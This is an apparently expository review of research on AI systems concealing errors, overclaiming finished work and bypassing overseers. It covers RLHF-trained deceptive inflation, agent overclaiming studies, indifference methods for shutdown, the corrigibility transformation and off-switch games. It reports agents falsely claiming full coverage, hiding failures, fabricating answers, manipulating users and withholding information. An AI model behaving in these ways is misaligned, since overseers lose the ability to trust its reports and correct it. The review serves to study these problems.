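Their Theorem 4.5 compares a policy that looks best but isn't with one that is best but doesn't look it. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J. Since G_obs − G always equals E⁺ − E⁻, the difference between its average overestimation and underestimation errors must be larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both. A higher overestimation error together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower J is overjustification.

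In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics processors. The agent can skip CUDA, install it with normal logging, or install it with a command that discards error messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the overseer can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If the overseer thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, they will rate an empty log well above an error message, and RLHF then trains the agent to discard its errors. In simulations, the agent switched to normal logging exactly where the theory predicted, as the overseer became more suspicious of empty logs or the penalty for discarding errors grew.

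In a second example, the agent has to install the NumPy package, and normal logging records nothing when the installation succeeds. An empty log could therefore mean that the agent succeeded or that it never tried. When the overseer was 90% confident that an empty log meant success, the trained agent skipped the installation. When the overseer was only 10% confident, the agent installed the package but produced a long log that the overseer didn't want.

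An overseer who knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly wouldn't be misled on average. In the 70% example, they would rate a clean log at 1 if the system shows its errors and at 0.7 if it hides them. Either way, the system's average rating would be 0.7, so it would gain nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

They also tried telling the learning algorithm what the overseer believes when they see each log. In three of four simulated cases, this led to the best policy where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so the overseer's comparisons cannot show how much they object to that setting. The theory also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world, so it leaves out agents that can influence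 the overseer's beliefs more directly by telling them how things went.

### Early evidence from human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect on real people. They trained two language models with about seven billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For question answering, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

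The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct judgements earned higher pay. The evaluators approved more of the models' work after training, although the work was barely more accurate:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
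|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on it and wrote slightly more tests. But its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence.

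When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward had caused the problem. The models are small and old by current standards, and the evaluators judged finished answers rather than an agent's account of a long job.

### How accurately current agents report their work

More recent studies compare what agents report with records of what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), agents had to review a collection of files and describe how thoroughly they had done it. The collections fitted within every model's input limit, and the instructions didn't pressure the agents to claim success. A file counted as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

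Across 1,140 runs with 12 models, agents failed to touch every file 67.9% of the time. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, they either falsely claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. The form this took varied widely between models:

| Model | Incomplete reviews, share of all runs | Of these: falsely claimed full coverage | Of these: left the gap out | Of these: admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
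| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Grok-4.6 failed to disclose the gap in 76% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5, but a test that checked only for false statements would make Grok seem much more honest than Opus.

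The figures also limit how much an overseer can infer from a claim of full coverage. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed full coverage in 409. Even if they claimed full coverage in all 366 complete reviews, only 47% of their claims (366 of 775) would be true, well below the 80% break-even point in cases A and B.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents missed 32% of them in runs where they touched every file and 58% where they falsely claimed to have read everything. They missed 77% in reviews where they admitted a gap, but in those cases the overseer knew that the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to delegate work to helper agents increased coverage, but most reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thoroughness because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, so the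 figures aren't rates for agents' work in general.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports sampled from real conversations between developers and coding agents. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports, and three or more in 13.1%. In one conversation from a related sample, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still not met.

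That related sample contained 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after developers challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. Sorting out a disputed report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was 5.6 minutes.

Records of the work make these claims easier to check. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the record, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same underlying model caught 60% when it had access to the record but was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

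*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.6% involved the agent reporting its own work inaccurately. That share grew over time, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so inaccurate reports didn't necessarily become more frequent. The count excludes omissions that developers didn't notice or didn't mention.

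Agents can report less honestly when something fails or when they are under pressure to report success. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents files that wouldn't open and downloads that failed. Most agents concealed the failure, and when a later question depended on the missing file, many made up an answer. *DecepEval* (2026) compared neutral instructions with ones that pushed agents to report success, and the pressure increased deception on all three kinds of task. One agent, warned that an honest report would bring an immediate penalty, understood the defect in the code but overstated how much of the work was complete.

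Developers report related problems in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

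### Evidence that training is the cause

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training often rewards a system for appearing to have finished a job. On easy tasks, a system that claims to have done the work has usually done it. Harder tasks take more effort, but it is still easy to claim they are finished. A grader who reads only the final message may then prefer a false claim of completion to an honest account of partial work.

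They also give a second explanation, in which the grader never rewards a false claim. If the model can finish every training task, "do the work" and "report that the work is done" earn the same reward, and the model may learn the second. The difference would appear only later, on harder tasks. Their study didn't test either explanation.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained copies of each version to believe either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. They then gave the copies coding tasks in which finishing meant breaking a promise. The late version broke its promise in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed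 the grader rewarded completion. The early version's behaviour depended far less on what it believed about the grader. The same pattern appeared on a second task, where success required falsifying numbers in a log. The later version of this model was therefore more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded, which could make its reports either less honest or more so.

### When ordinary training makes reports more honest

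In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when a reward teaches a model to report a fault rather than deny it. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a program is correct. If it answers "correct", it gets a reward b, and nobody checks the answer. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input, and it gets a reward r only if the program fails on that input. On a faulty program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, much like a clean log from a system that has hidden an error.

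Let p be the probability that the model's proof of a bug works, r the reward if it does, and b the reward for bluffing. The average reward for reporting the bug is then pr. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it should favour honesty when pr is greater than b. If p is 0.7 and r is 1, the average reward for reporting is 0.7, so honesty has the advantage when the reward for bluffing is 0.5 but loses it when that reward is 0.9.

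The researchers tested this prediction on logic problems, on programs, and on school mathematics where the model could answer "I don't know". They counted honesty as collapsed if the model gave the honest kind of answer in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. Honesty did not end up collapsed in any run where the starting ratio was above 1, though it sometimes fell sharply before recovering. The early fall came from the programs that really were correct, because training on those also strengthened the answer "correct" until the model had learned to handle them.

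Honesty could also survive slightly below the threshold, because the model got better at proving faults as it trained. On one set of logic problems with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs. Honesty collapsed in all four comparison runs, where honest answers earned the same average reward at the start, but at random, so better proofs brought no extra reward.

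Too large a reward for reporting faults can cause false alarms. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy, and an overseer who trusted those reports would stop a lot of good work. A temporary increase worked better on one set of logic problems. Models that first trained with a generous reward for honest answers stayed at least 67% honest after the researchers cut the ratio to 0.92, while models trained at that ratio from the start ended up at most 47% honest. All these models were small, and a program could check their proofs, but often no program can check an agent's account of a long job.

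There are also signs of improvement in large deployed models. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "dramatic reductions" in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. It also mentions that the model occasionally reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work, without writing that reasoning down. The summary doesn't show which part of training reduced the omissions.

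Making a model more honest on one kind of task may not make it more honest on another. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and reduced such claims by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks. The file reviews were long but possible to finish, and Smyth and colleagues found that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete.

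## Why indifference methods do not make a system inform its overseer

A system has a reason to hide bad news when a warning can lead the overseer to stop it and being stopped would reduce its reward. Indifference methods change the reward so that the system receives the same amount whatever the overseer requests. This removes its incentive to mislead the overseer into letting a plan run, but does not give it an incentive to tell the overseer the truth.

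### Compensating the system for a stop

The oldest of these methods is utility indifference, which Carey and Everitt trace to a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It uses one reward function, Rᴺ, for the system's normal task and another, Rˢ, for shutting down. It adds a compensating term to the reward so that shutting down is worth exactly as much to the system as continuing. This avoids the problem that Soares and colleagues found with shutdown rewards that are too low or too high.

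Write π₁ for the way the system acts before the request, including what it reports. H = 1 means that the overseer lets it continue, and H = 0 is a request to stop. The method has three steps:

1. For each π₁, find the system's best response to each request.
2. Calculate the compensation f(π₁) = E[Rᴺ | H = 1] − E[Rˢ | H = 0].
3. Pay the system Rᴺ if the overseer lets it continue, and Rˢ + f(π₁) if the overseer asks it to stop.

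Before the request arrives, the system therefore expects to earn

P(H = 1) × E[Rᴺ | H = 1] + P(H = 0) × (E[Rˢ | H = 0] + f(π₁)) = E[Rᴺ | H = 1].

The shutdown reward cancels and the two probabilities add up to 1, so the system's expected reward does not depend on the chance of a stop. If the system gets a reward of 1 for finishing a plan and 0 for shutting down, the compensation is 1, and its expected reward is 1 whether the overseer stops a tenth of its plans or half of them. The system therefore makes its first decision as if no stop request could come.

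Once a stop request arrives, the compensation is fixed and only Rˢ affects what the system does next. Carey and Everitt set Rˢ to 0 if the system shuts down and to a large negative number, −k, if it keeps running, so the system obeys if it can.

A system that plans as if nobody will stop it has no reason to make sure it can still be stopped. Suppose it can launch a helper that nobody can shut down and that raises its reward for finishing from 1 to 1.1. Suppose also that a stop request would then reduce the system's reward by 100. Its compensation for being stopped would rise by the same 100, so the system still expects a reward of 1.1 with the helper and 1 without it, and it launches the helper.

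### Cutting the path through the overseer

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, fixes the problem with the helper. The system chooses the policy that maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)].

As in the definition of obedience, "do" means that someone sets the request from outside. The system has to do well both when the imposed request is permission to continue and when it is a stop, and its influence over which request the overseer would actually make doesn't count. Launching the helper now scores 1.1 − 100 = −98.9, while leaving it alone scores 1.

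The method separates what happens in the world from what the system earns reward for:

- what happens: report → overseer's belief → request → system's response → shutdown
- what earns reward: imposed request → system's response → shutdown → reward

The report still affects the overseer's belief, and the belief still affects the real request. But the reward depends on an imposed request, which the report does not affect. Carey and Everitt describe this as a special case of a path-specific objective, which counts a decision's effects along some causal paths and ignores its effects along others. Here the designer blocks only the path from the first decision to the request. The objective still counts the helper's direct effect on shutdown, so the system still has a reason not to launch the helper.

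Carey and Everitt make the same distinction for utility indifference, but a calculation that includes reports shows that the distinction is less sharp there. Suppose the system receives a reward of 1 for a sound plan and 0.5 for a flawed one. In case A, where 90% of plans are sound, causal indifference gives a score of 0.95 however the system reports. Utility indifference averages the reward only over plans that the overseer lets run, and the reports affect which plans those are. If the system reports every flaw, only sound plans run, so its expected reward is 1, compared with 0.95 if every plan ran.

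This rewards the system for getting below-average plans stopped, although it looks like a reward for honesty. If a tenth of the sound plans earned the system 1.2, it would do best by raising false alarms about all the other sound plans, provided the overseer believed them. The effect disappears if the designer calculates the compensation separately for each kind of plan, because stopping a plan then gives the system exactly what that plan would have earned.

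### What the cut does to reports

The examples in cases A and B show how much the cut removes. Suppose again that the system earns 1 when its plan runs and 0 when the overseer stops it. The table compares this ordinary reward with causal indifference, and adds the average result for the human:

| What the system reports | Ordinary reward, A / B | Reward under causal indifference, A / B | Human's average, A / B |
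|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 / 0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0 |
| The truth about each plan | 0.9 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| "Sound" every time, and the overseer believes it | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / −1.5 |

In case B, the ordinary reward is highest when the system lies, but it also gives the system a reason to prefer the truth to silence. Indifference removes both incentives. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that causal indifference does not give the system an incentive to inform the human properly.

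When a system gets the same reward for every report, small drawbacks, such as the time a report takes to write, decide which one it gives. If writing a warning takes time worth 0.01 to the system, it does better by leaving the warning out. Training also doesn't tend to correct an omission that began by accident, because the omission doesn't reduce the system's reward.

Small rewards for honesty can be just as decisive. Under the ordinary reward in case B, a bonus for truthful reports would have to exceed 0.5 per plan to make honesty more rewarding than lying, but under indifference it only has to exceed the reward the system loses by writing the report. Carey and Everitt suggest a combination of this kind, in which designers train a system to describe the consequences of its plans and use indifference to remove the incentive to lie. The designers would still need a way to recognise truthful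 reports before they could reward them.

### The assumption behind Propositions 16 and 17

Carey and Everitt do prove that indifference can produce a system with the properties they want, but their proofs assume the overseer's vigilance. Proposition 16, on utility indifference, has four conditions:

1. Any policy whose first stage maximises E[Rᴺ | H = 1] ensures that the overseer is vigilant.
2. Any such first stage leaves the system able to obey the stop requests it receives.
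3. Either request has some chance of occurring, whatever the system does.
4. Shutting the system down leaves the human at or above the neutral level on average, whatever the system does.

If these conditions hold and k is large enough, the system is weakly shutdown instructable, meaning it obeys every request its overseer actually makes. Proposition 17 shows that causal indifference gives full shutdown instructability under weaker conditions. These are that at least one obedient policy exists and that, for every sufficiently large k, the best-scoring policies are cautious and ensure vigilance.

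Carey and Everitt call the first condition a bridging assumption because it connects indifference to vigilance. The proofs derive vigilance directly from this assumption, and most of the rest of each proof shows that a large enough k secures obedience. For example, if a system can earn at most 1 from its task, and one of its policies would ignore 1% of imposed stop requests, the proof of Proposition 17 uses a k above 200 to rule out that policy. Neither proof gives the system a reason to tell the overseer anything.

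The bridging assumption could hold if the overseer had good monitoring tools and the system would have to give up some reward to interfere with them. It can also hold without any information reaching the overseer, who can stay vigilant by letting every plan run in case A or stopping every plan in case B. (Stopping every plan violates the third condition of Proposition 16. If no plan ever runs, E[Rᴺ | H = 1] has no value, so the compensation is undefined. Causal indifference avoids this difficulty by imposing the request.)

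### A system that manipulates for another reason

Example 25 in Carey and Everitt's paper shows how the bridging assumption can fail. Half the users of a system want it to keep running and half want it to stop. Left alone, they ask for what they want. The system can manipulate them before they decide. If it does, users who want it to stop fail to ask half the time.

If the user lets the system continue, it earns 1 for running, plus a bonus γ if it manipulated the user. If the user asks it to stop, it earns 0 for stopping and −1 for continuing. The bonus can be any positive amount, and the system gets it whether or not the manipulation changes the user's request. A chatbot might be in this position if it earned extra reward for flattery and flattery also made users reluctant to leave.

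Utility indifference compares 1 + γ for manipulating with 1 for not manipulating. Causal indifference makes the same comparison, since an obedient system earns 0 when someone imposes a stop. Under both methods the system manipulates its users and then obeys them. If running is worth +1 to a user who wants it and −3 to one who does not, the results are:

| User | Share of users | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
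|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the system to continue | 1/2 | +1 | +1 |
| Wants it to stop, and would ask even if manipulated | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants it to stop, but fails to ask if manipulated | 1/4 | 0 | −3 |
| Average | | +0.5 | −0.25 |

Carey and Everitt also state an average of −1/4 for the manipulating policy, which doesn't follow from the payoffs they print. Their figure gives the user's utility as s(3l − 4), where s is 1 if the system keeps running and l is 1 if the user wants it to. With that formula, running is worth −1 to users who want it and −4 to the others, and the policy's average would be −1.5. Swapping the 3 and the 4 gives the payoffs in the table and an average of exactly −1/4, but the accompanying text repeats the −4, so this correction is a guess. With payoffs of +1 and −4, the average would be −0.5, and users would still be worse off than under shutdown.

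The figure's formula for the request also appears to have "and" and "or" swapped. Under the printed formula, half of the unmanipulated users who want the system to continue would ask it to stop, which contradicts the description.

When a system manipulates users without aiming to change their requests, removing the reward for changing requests leaves the manipulation in place. Carey's thesis uses the term "impact incentive" for a tendency to influence something, whether the influence earns utility or is "a mere side-effect". Indifference removes the instrumental control incentive over the request, but an impact incentive can remain. The same reasoning applies to a system that leaves out warnings because it writes short reports to save time.

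### The Corrigibility Transformation

A more recent paper, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), applies a similar idea to any correction of an agent's goal, including shutdown. Its method starts with an agent that has some original goal and changes the agent's reward in three steps.

The agent receives a separate reward for each action, equal to the total future reward predicted under the original goal if the agent takes that action and then continues as well as it can. The agent no longer maximises later rewards directly, but the predicted total is still higher for actions that protect the original goal from correction.

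Second, each action now includes a choice to accept or reject any correction that arrives through proper channels. Rejecting a correction carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to give anything up to prevent corrections in other ways.

Third, the agent earns the value predicted for its action as if it had rejected corrections, whether or not it did, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them.

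Suppose a task is worth 10, disabling the off-switch costs 1, a correction would reduce the value under the original goal to 0, and δ is 0.5. If the overseer will send a correction unless the switch is disabled, the four options compare as follows:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject corrections | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept corrections | 0 | 10.5 |
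| Disable the switch, reject corrections | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept corrections | 9 | 9.5 |

The best choice is now to do the task, leave the switch alone and accept the correction. Hudson proves that the transformation works for every goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. It also doesn't reduce performance before a correction signal arrives, provided the environment doesn't respond to which goal the agent has. The agent can receive its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't raise the reward by using that action to change its own beliefs or goal. Hudson points out that utility indifference lacks this protection and can reward an agent for convincing itself to have high expectations before a shutdown.

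Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks in two grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time, unless it first pressed a button to disable them. Some tiles sent proper shutdown signals and others sent improper ones. When only the proper tile was active, transformed agents accepted shutdown in 92% of runs, about as often as the signal arrived. Agents that had no option to refuse were shut down in only 2% of runs, because being forced to obey had taught most of them to disable the tile first.

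In the second experiment, agents earned reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered a correction that switched the agent to a policy of picking only ripe ones. In the setting with the most fruit, agents that couldn't refuse the correction learned to pick unripe fruit mostly where nobody was supervising. They picked about five there, but only 0.33 on average under supervision. Transformed agents didn't avoid supervision in this way, and 98% of them accepted the correction, after about two steps on average. A large reward for being corrected worked nearly as well in this setting, but made agents pass up ripe fruit to look for a correction.

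These experiments are relevant to one of the dangers Hudson lists, that agents resisting correction may hide information that would lead people to correct them. However, the agents in the experiments had no way to tell anyone anything. The tile or the fruit triggered the signal automatically, so the experiments tested whether an agent avoids being seen but not whether it would volunteer what it knows.

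The reward formula suggests that the transformed agent would not inform its overseer. Suppose the effort of faking a log reduces its reward by 0.2 and the effort of writing a full report reduces it by 0.1. With the numbers above, the agent gets 10.3 for faking the log, 10.4 for the full report and 10.5 for saying nothing. The transformation discourages concealment that takes effort, but silence usually takes less effort than disclosure. Hudson notes in a footnote that the method doesn't strictly discourage an agent from preventing corrections when it loses no reward by doing so, and recommends making the agent lose reward if it disrupts the channels for correction. That helps to protect a switch or a message line, but an agent can leave a flaw out of its report without disrupting any channel.

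Hudson's definition of a corrigible goal has the same implication. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if proper signals could no longer change the goal. The prospect of a useful correction therefore gives the agent no reason to make a report or to avoid one.

Hudson says that the transformation covers only accepting shutdown, and that any incentive to keep the human informed would have to come from the original goal. If the original goal gives a reward of 0.2 for a full report, the transformed agent gets 10.6 for reporting and 10.5 for silence, so it reports. Without the transformation, 0.2 would be far too little to offset the loss of 10 that a correction could bring. But the transformation also preserves any reason to hide things that doesn't involve correction. If the original goal rewards high ratings from the overseer, and admitting a failure lowers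 the rating, the transformed agent still gets more reward by hiding the failure.

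## Systems that share the overseer's goal but know more

Unlike an indifferent system, a system that earns exactly what the human earns gains by reporting accurately. In case A, where 90% of plans are sound, warning the overseer about each flawed plan raises the average earnings of each from 0.5 to 0.9.

Even a system that shares the overseer's goal may do better by acting without permission, or by hiding part of what the overseer would otherwise see.

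### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant have the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) notes that teaching and learning need no separate reward in such a game, because the two earn the most when the human teaches and the assistant learns. An early and influential version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), from 2016. Carey and Everitt summarize it as choosing the policy with the highest E[U], where U depends on preferences that the system can't observe directly.

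*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this idea to shutdown. A robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the human either switches it off or lets it go ahead.

The earlier plan that deletes old backups is worth 1 to four in five overseers and −3 to the rest. It fits this game if the overseers know about the deletion. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.8 on average because the overseers who need the backups stop the plan.

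The same reasoning works for any plan. If the overseer knows the plan's value to them, V, waiting always yields the larger of V and 0. On average, waiting is therefore at least as good as acting or switching off, and it is better whenever V could be either positive or negative. The system defers because it is unsure of V, and waiting has no advantage once it is certain.

Whether the system defers also depends on how good the overseer's decisions are and how much making them lowers the overseer's payoff. If overseers in the example make the wrong request with probability e, waiting is worth 0.8 − 1.4e, and the system does better by acting alone once e exceeds about 43%. The system also does better by acting alone if overseers never make mistakes but each decision lowers their payoff by more than 0.6.

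### Why deference needs a report

The original off-switch game assumes that the overseer knows everything the system knows. In case B, the system knows whether each plan is sound, and the overseer knows only that half of them are. A silent system that waits for permission on every plan earns 0, because the overseer stops everything. A silent system that runs the sound plans without asking and drops the flawed ones earns 0.5, so it has a reason to bypass the overseer because they share a goal.

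A truthful one-bit message, "sound" or "flawed", removes that reason. The overseer approves the sound plans and stops the others, so deferring also yields 0.5. But this is only a tie, and even a small cost of asking would make acting alone the better choice. To make deference strictly better, the overseer has to know something too. Suppose one in five overseers has changed their mind about the project, so that running even a sound plan is now worth −3 to them:

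| What the system does | All overseers want sound plans to run | One in five doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for permission every time, says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Runs sound plans without asking, drops flawed ones | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reports whether the plan is sound, then waits | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the last column, when the system reports and waits, the decision draws on both what the system knows about the plan and what the overseer knows about their own wishes. Waiting without a report still earns less than acting alone, so deferring is worthwhile only if the system also reports.

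The system can sometimes inform the overseer without an explicit report. If it drops every flawed plan and asks permission only for sound ones, the overseer can infer from a request that the plan is sound. This works as well as an explicit report, but only if the overseer knows the system's policy. An overseer who treats each request as a random plan from case B will stop every plan.

### The partially observable off-switch game

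Garber and colleagues turned this situation into a general model. Chance picks a state of the world, and the human and the system each observe part of it. The system then acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the human decides. Both receive the same payoff. The model assumes that the human is rational, that asking the human carries no penalty, that both sides know the rules and that they interact only once.

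In the File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files, and the system has obtained code to do it. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The code was written for either version 1.0 (legacy) or version 2.0 (modern), and only the system knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
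|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always waits, a user with version 1.0 says no, since running the code is worth −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 says yes, and gains 2 on average. The overall average is therefore 1.

The best pair of policies earns 1.75. The system runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, so the user can infer from a request that the code is modern. Users with version 1.0 refuse and avoid the crash, while users with version 2.0 accept and gain 5. However, legacy code sometimes fails on version 2.0, which loses 1.

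This system isn't obedient in Carey and Everitt's terms, because legacy code would run even if someone set the user's request to "stop". The best policy bypasses the user half the time, even though the system shares the user's goal and the user is rational.

If the system could say which kind of code it had, the user could approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average payoff would rise to 2. If the user told the system their version instead, the system could make the same choices alone and also earn 2. Garber and colleagues prove the general result that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which the side receiving the information makes all the decisions. The payoff is the same whichever side reports, but the human makes the decisions only if the system gives the full report.

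### When more information reduces deference

One might expect the system to defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that this can fail with a variant of the game that has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| User's version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the system does best by always waiting for approval. Users with version 2.0 approve and the others refuse, for an average payoff of 1. If the user sees the full number, always waiting would earn 7/6, but the system can raise the average to 4/3 by running type A code without asking. Users with version 1.0 can then refuse type B code, and those with version 1.1 can accept it, because they know every request concerns type B. The extra digit makes the user's decisions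 about type B code more valuable, so the system leaves type A code out of its requests to let users make those decisions.

Letting the system send more messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues prove that, however many messages a system already has, in some games adding one more changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. They also prove that extra messages never lower the best achievable payoff.

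Suppose a system proposes upgrades, rollbacks and routine clean-ups, and can attach one of two labels to each request. An overseer who should approve an upgrade should usually refuse a rollback, and vice versa, so the two need different labels. Clean-ups are usually worth running, but putting them under either label would make that label less clear. The system may then do best to reserve the labels for upgrades and rollbacks and run clean-ups without asking. With a third label, it could ask about all three without any loss.

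A partial report can therefore improve results while leaving the overseer with fewer decisions to make. A designer who wants to keep the overseer in charge has to either give the system enough room to report everything relevant or require it to wait, accepting worse results.

Garber and colleagues also consider a less sophisticated human, who infers nothing from the system's request for permission. Giving this human more information can lower the payoff. Suppose the system in case A knows which plans are flawed, drops them, and must get permission to run the rest. An overseer who thinks that 90% of the submitted plans are sound approves them all, and the average payoff is 0.9. Suppose the overseer also sees the results of the automatic check from earlier, which wrongly flags 5% of sound plans. They don't realise that the system has already removed the flawed plans, so they stop every flagged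 plan, and the average falls to 0.855. A system with the same goal as this overseer would gain by hiding the check's result. It would do just as well by explaining that it had already dropped the flawed plans, if the overseer believed it.

### When a helpful system hides what the human sees

Emmons and colleagues studied this kind of hiding, which they call observation interference. An action interferes if the system could have had the same effect on the world, for the same immediate reward, while giving the human a more informative signal. So a system isn't interfering if it leaves the human less informed because informing them would take effort. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other, perhaps by adding noise, without knowing the true state of the world.

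They found three reasons why an assistant that shares the human's goal might interfere.

The system may need to use interference to send a message. Suppose the system in case B can't speak, but it can blank a display that shows when the plan will finish. If it blanks the display only for flawed plans, an overseer who knows this can tell which plans are flawed and earns 0.5 instead of 0. The overseer can't see when the flawed plans would finish, but will stop those plans anyway. If the system could say which plans are flawed, it could leave the display on.

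This seems to contradict a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't make a lone decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by looking at the system's policy as a whole. Even though blanking the display hides something on that occasion, the overseer can learn something from the rule for when the system blanks it. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the system's policy as a whole doesn't interfere.

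The system may also interfere to find out what the human prefers. Suppose an assistant has 100 jobs to do and doesn't know whether its overseer values speed or thoroughness. On the first job, the overseer chooses between a fast plan and a thorough one, but the fast plan has a fault that makes it the worse choice for everybody. Any overseer who sees the fault picks the thorough plan, so the choice reveals nothing about their preference. If the assistant hides the fault, overseers who value speed will pick the fast plan. Suppose this mistake loses them 1 unit of value, while knowing an overseer's preference adds 0.1 on each of the 99 later jobs. Hiding the fault then produces a net gain of 8.9 for overseers who value speed and 9.9 for the others.

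This incentive arises when the human considers only the immediate result of each choice. Emmons and colleagues prove that it disappears if the human plays optimally, because the human's choices can then convey the information the assistant needs, though this may require an unnatural code. The incentive also disappears if the human has a channel for telling the assistant what they prefer, so the practical remedy is for the assistant to ask.

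The remaining reason to hide information is that overseers make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. In one common form, an overseer lets a plan run with probability eᵛ / (eᵛ + 1), where v is how much better running is than stopping. Suppose v is equally likely to be 2 or 8. An overseer who knows only the average of 5 stops the plan by mistake 0.7% of the time. One who knows the exact value stops it 12% of the time when v is 2 and almost never when v is 8, or 6% of the time overall. The average payoff falls from 4.97 to 4.88, so a system that shares the overseer's goal does better by hiding the exact value. An overseer who never made mistakes would let the plan run with or without that information, because running is better than stopping in both cases.

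The system's interference leaves the human less certain than they could be, but it doesn't have to give them false beliefs. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the system's policy can still assign correct probabilities to states of the world, so they call this interference rather than deception.

Emmons and colleagues also measured the trade-off in an experimental model. Interference let the assistant communicate private information but destroyed other useful information. The assistant's incentive to interfere grew with the amount of private information it had.

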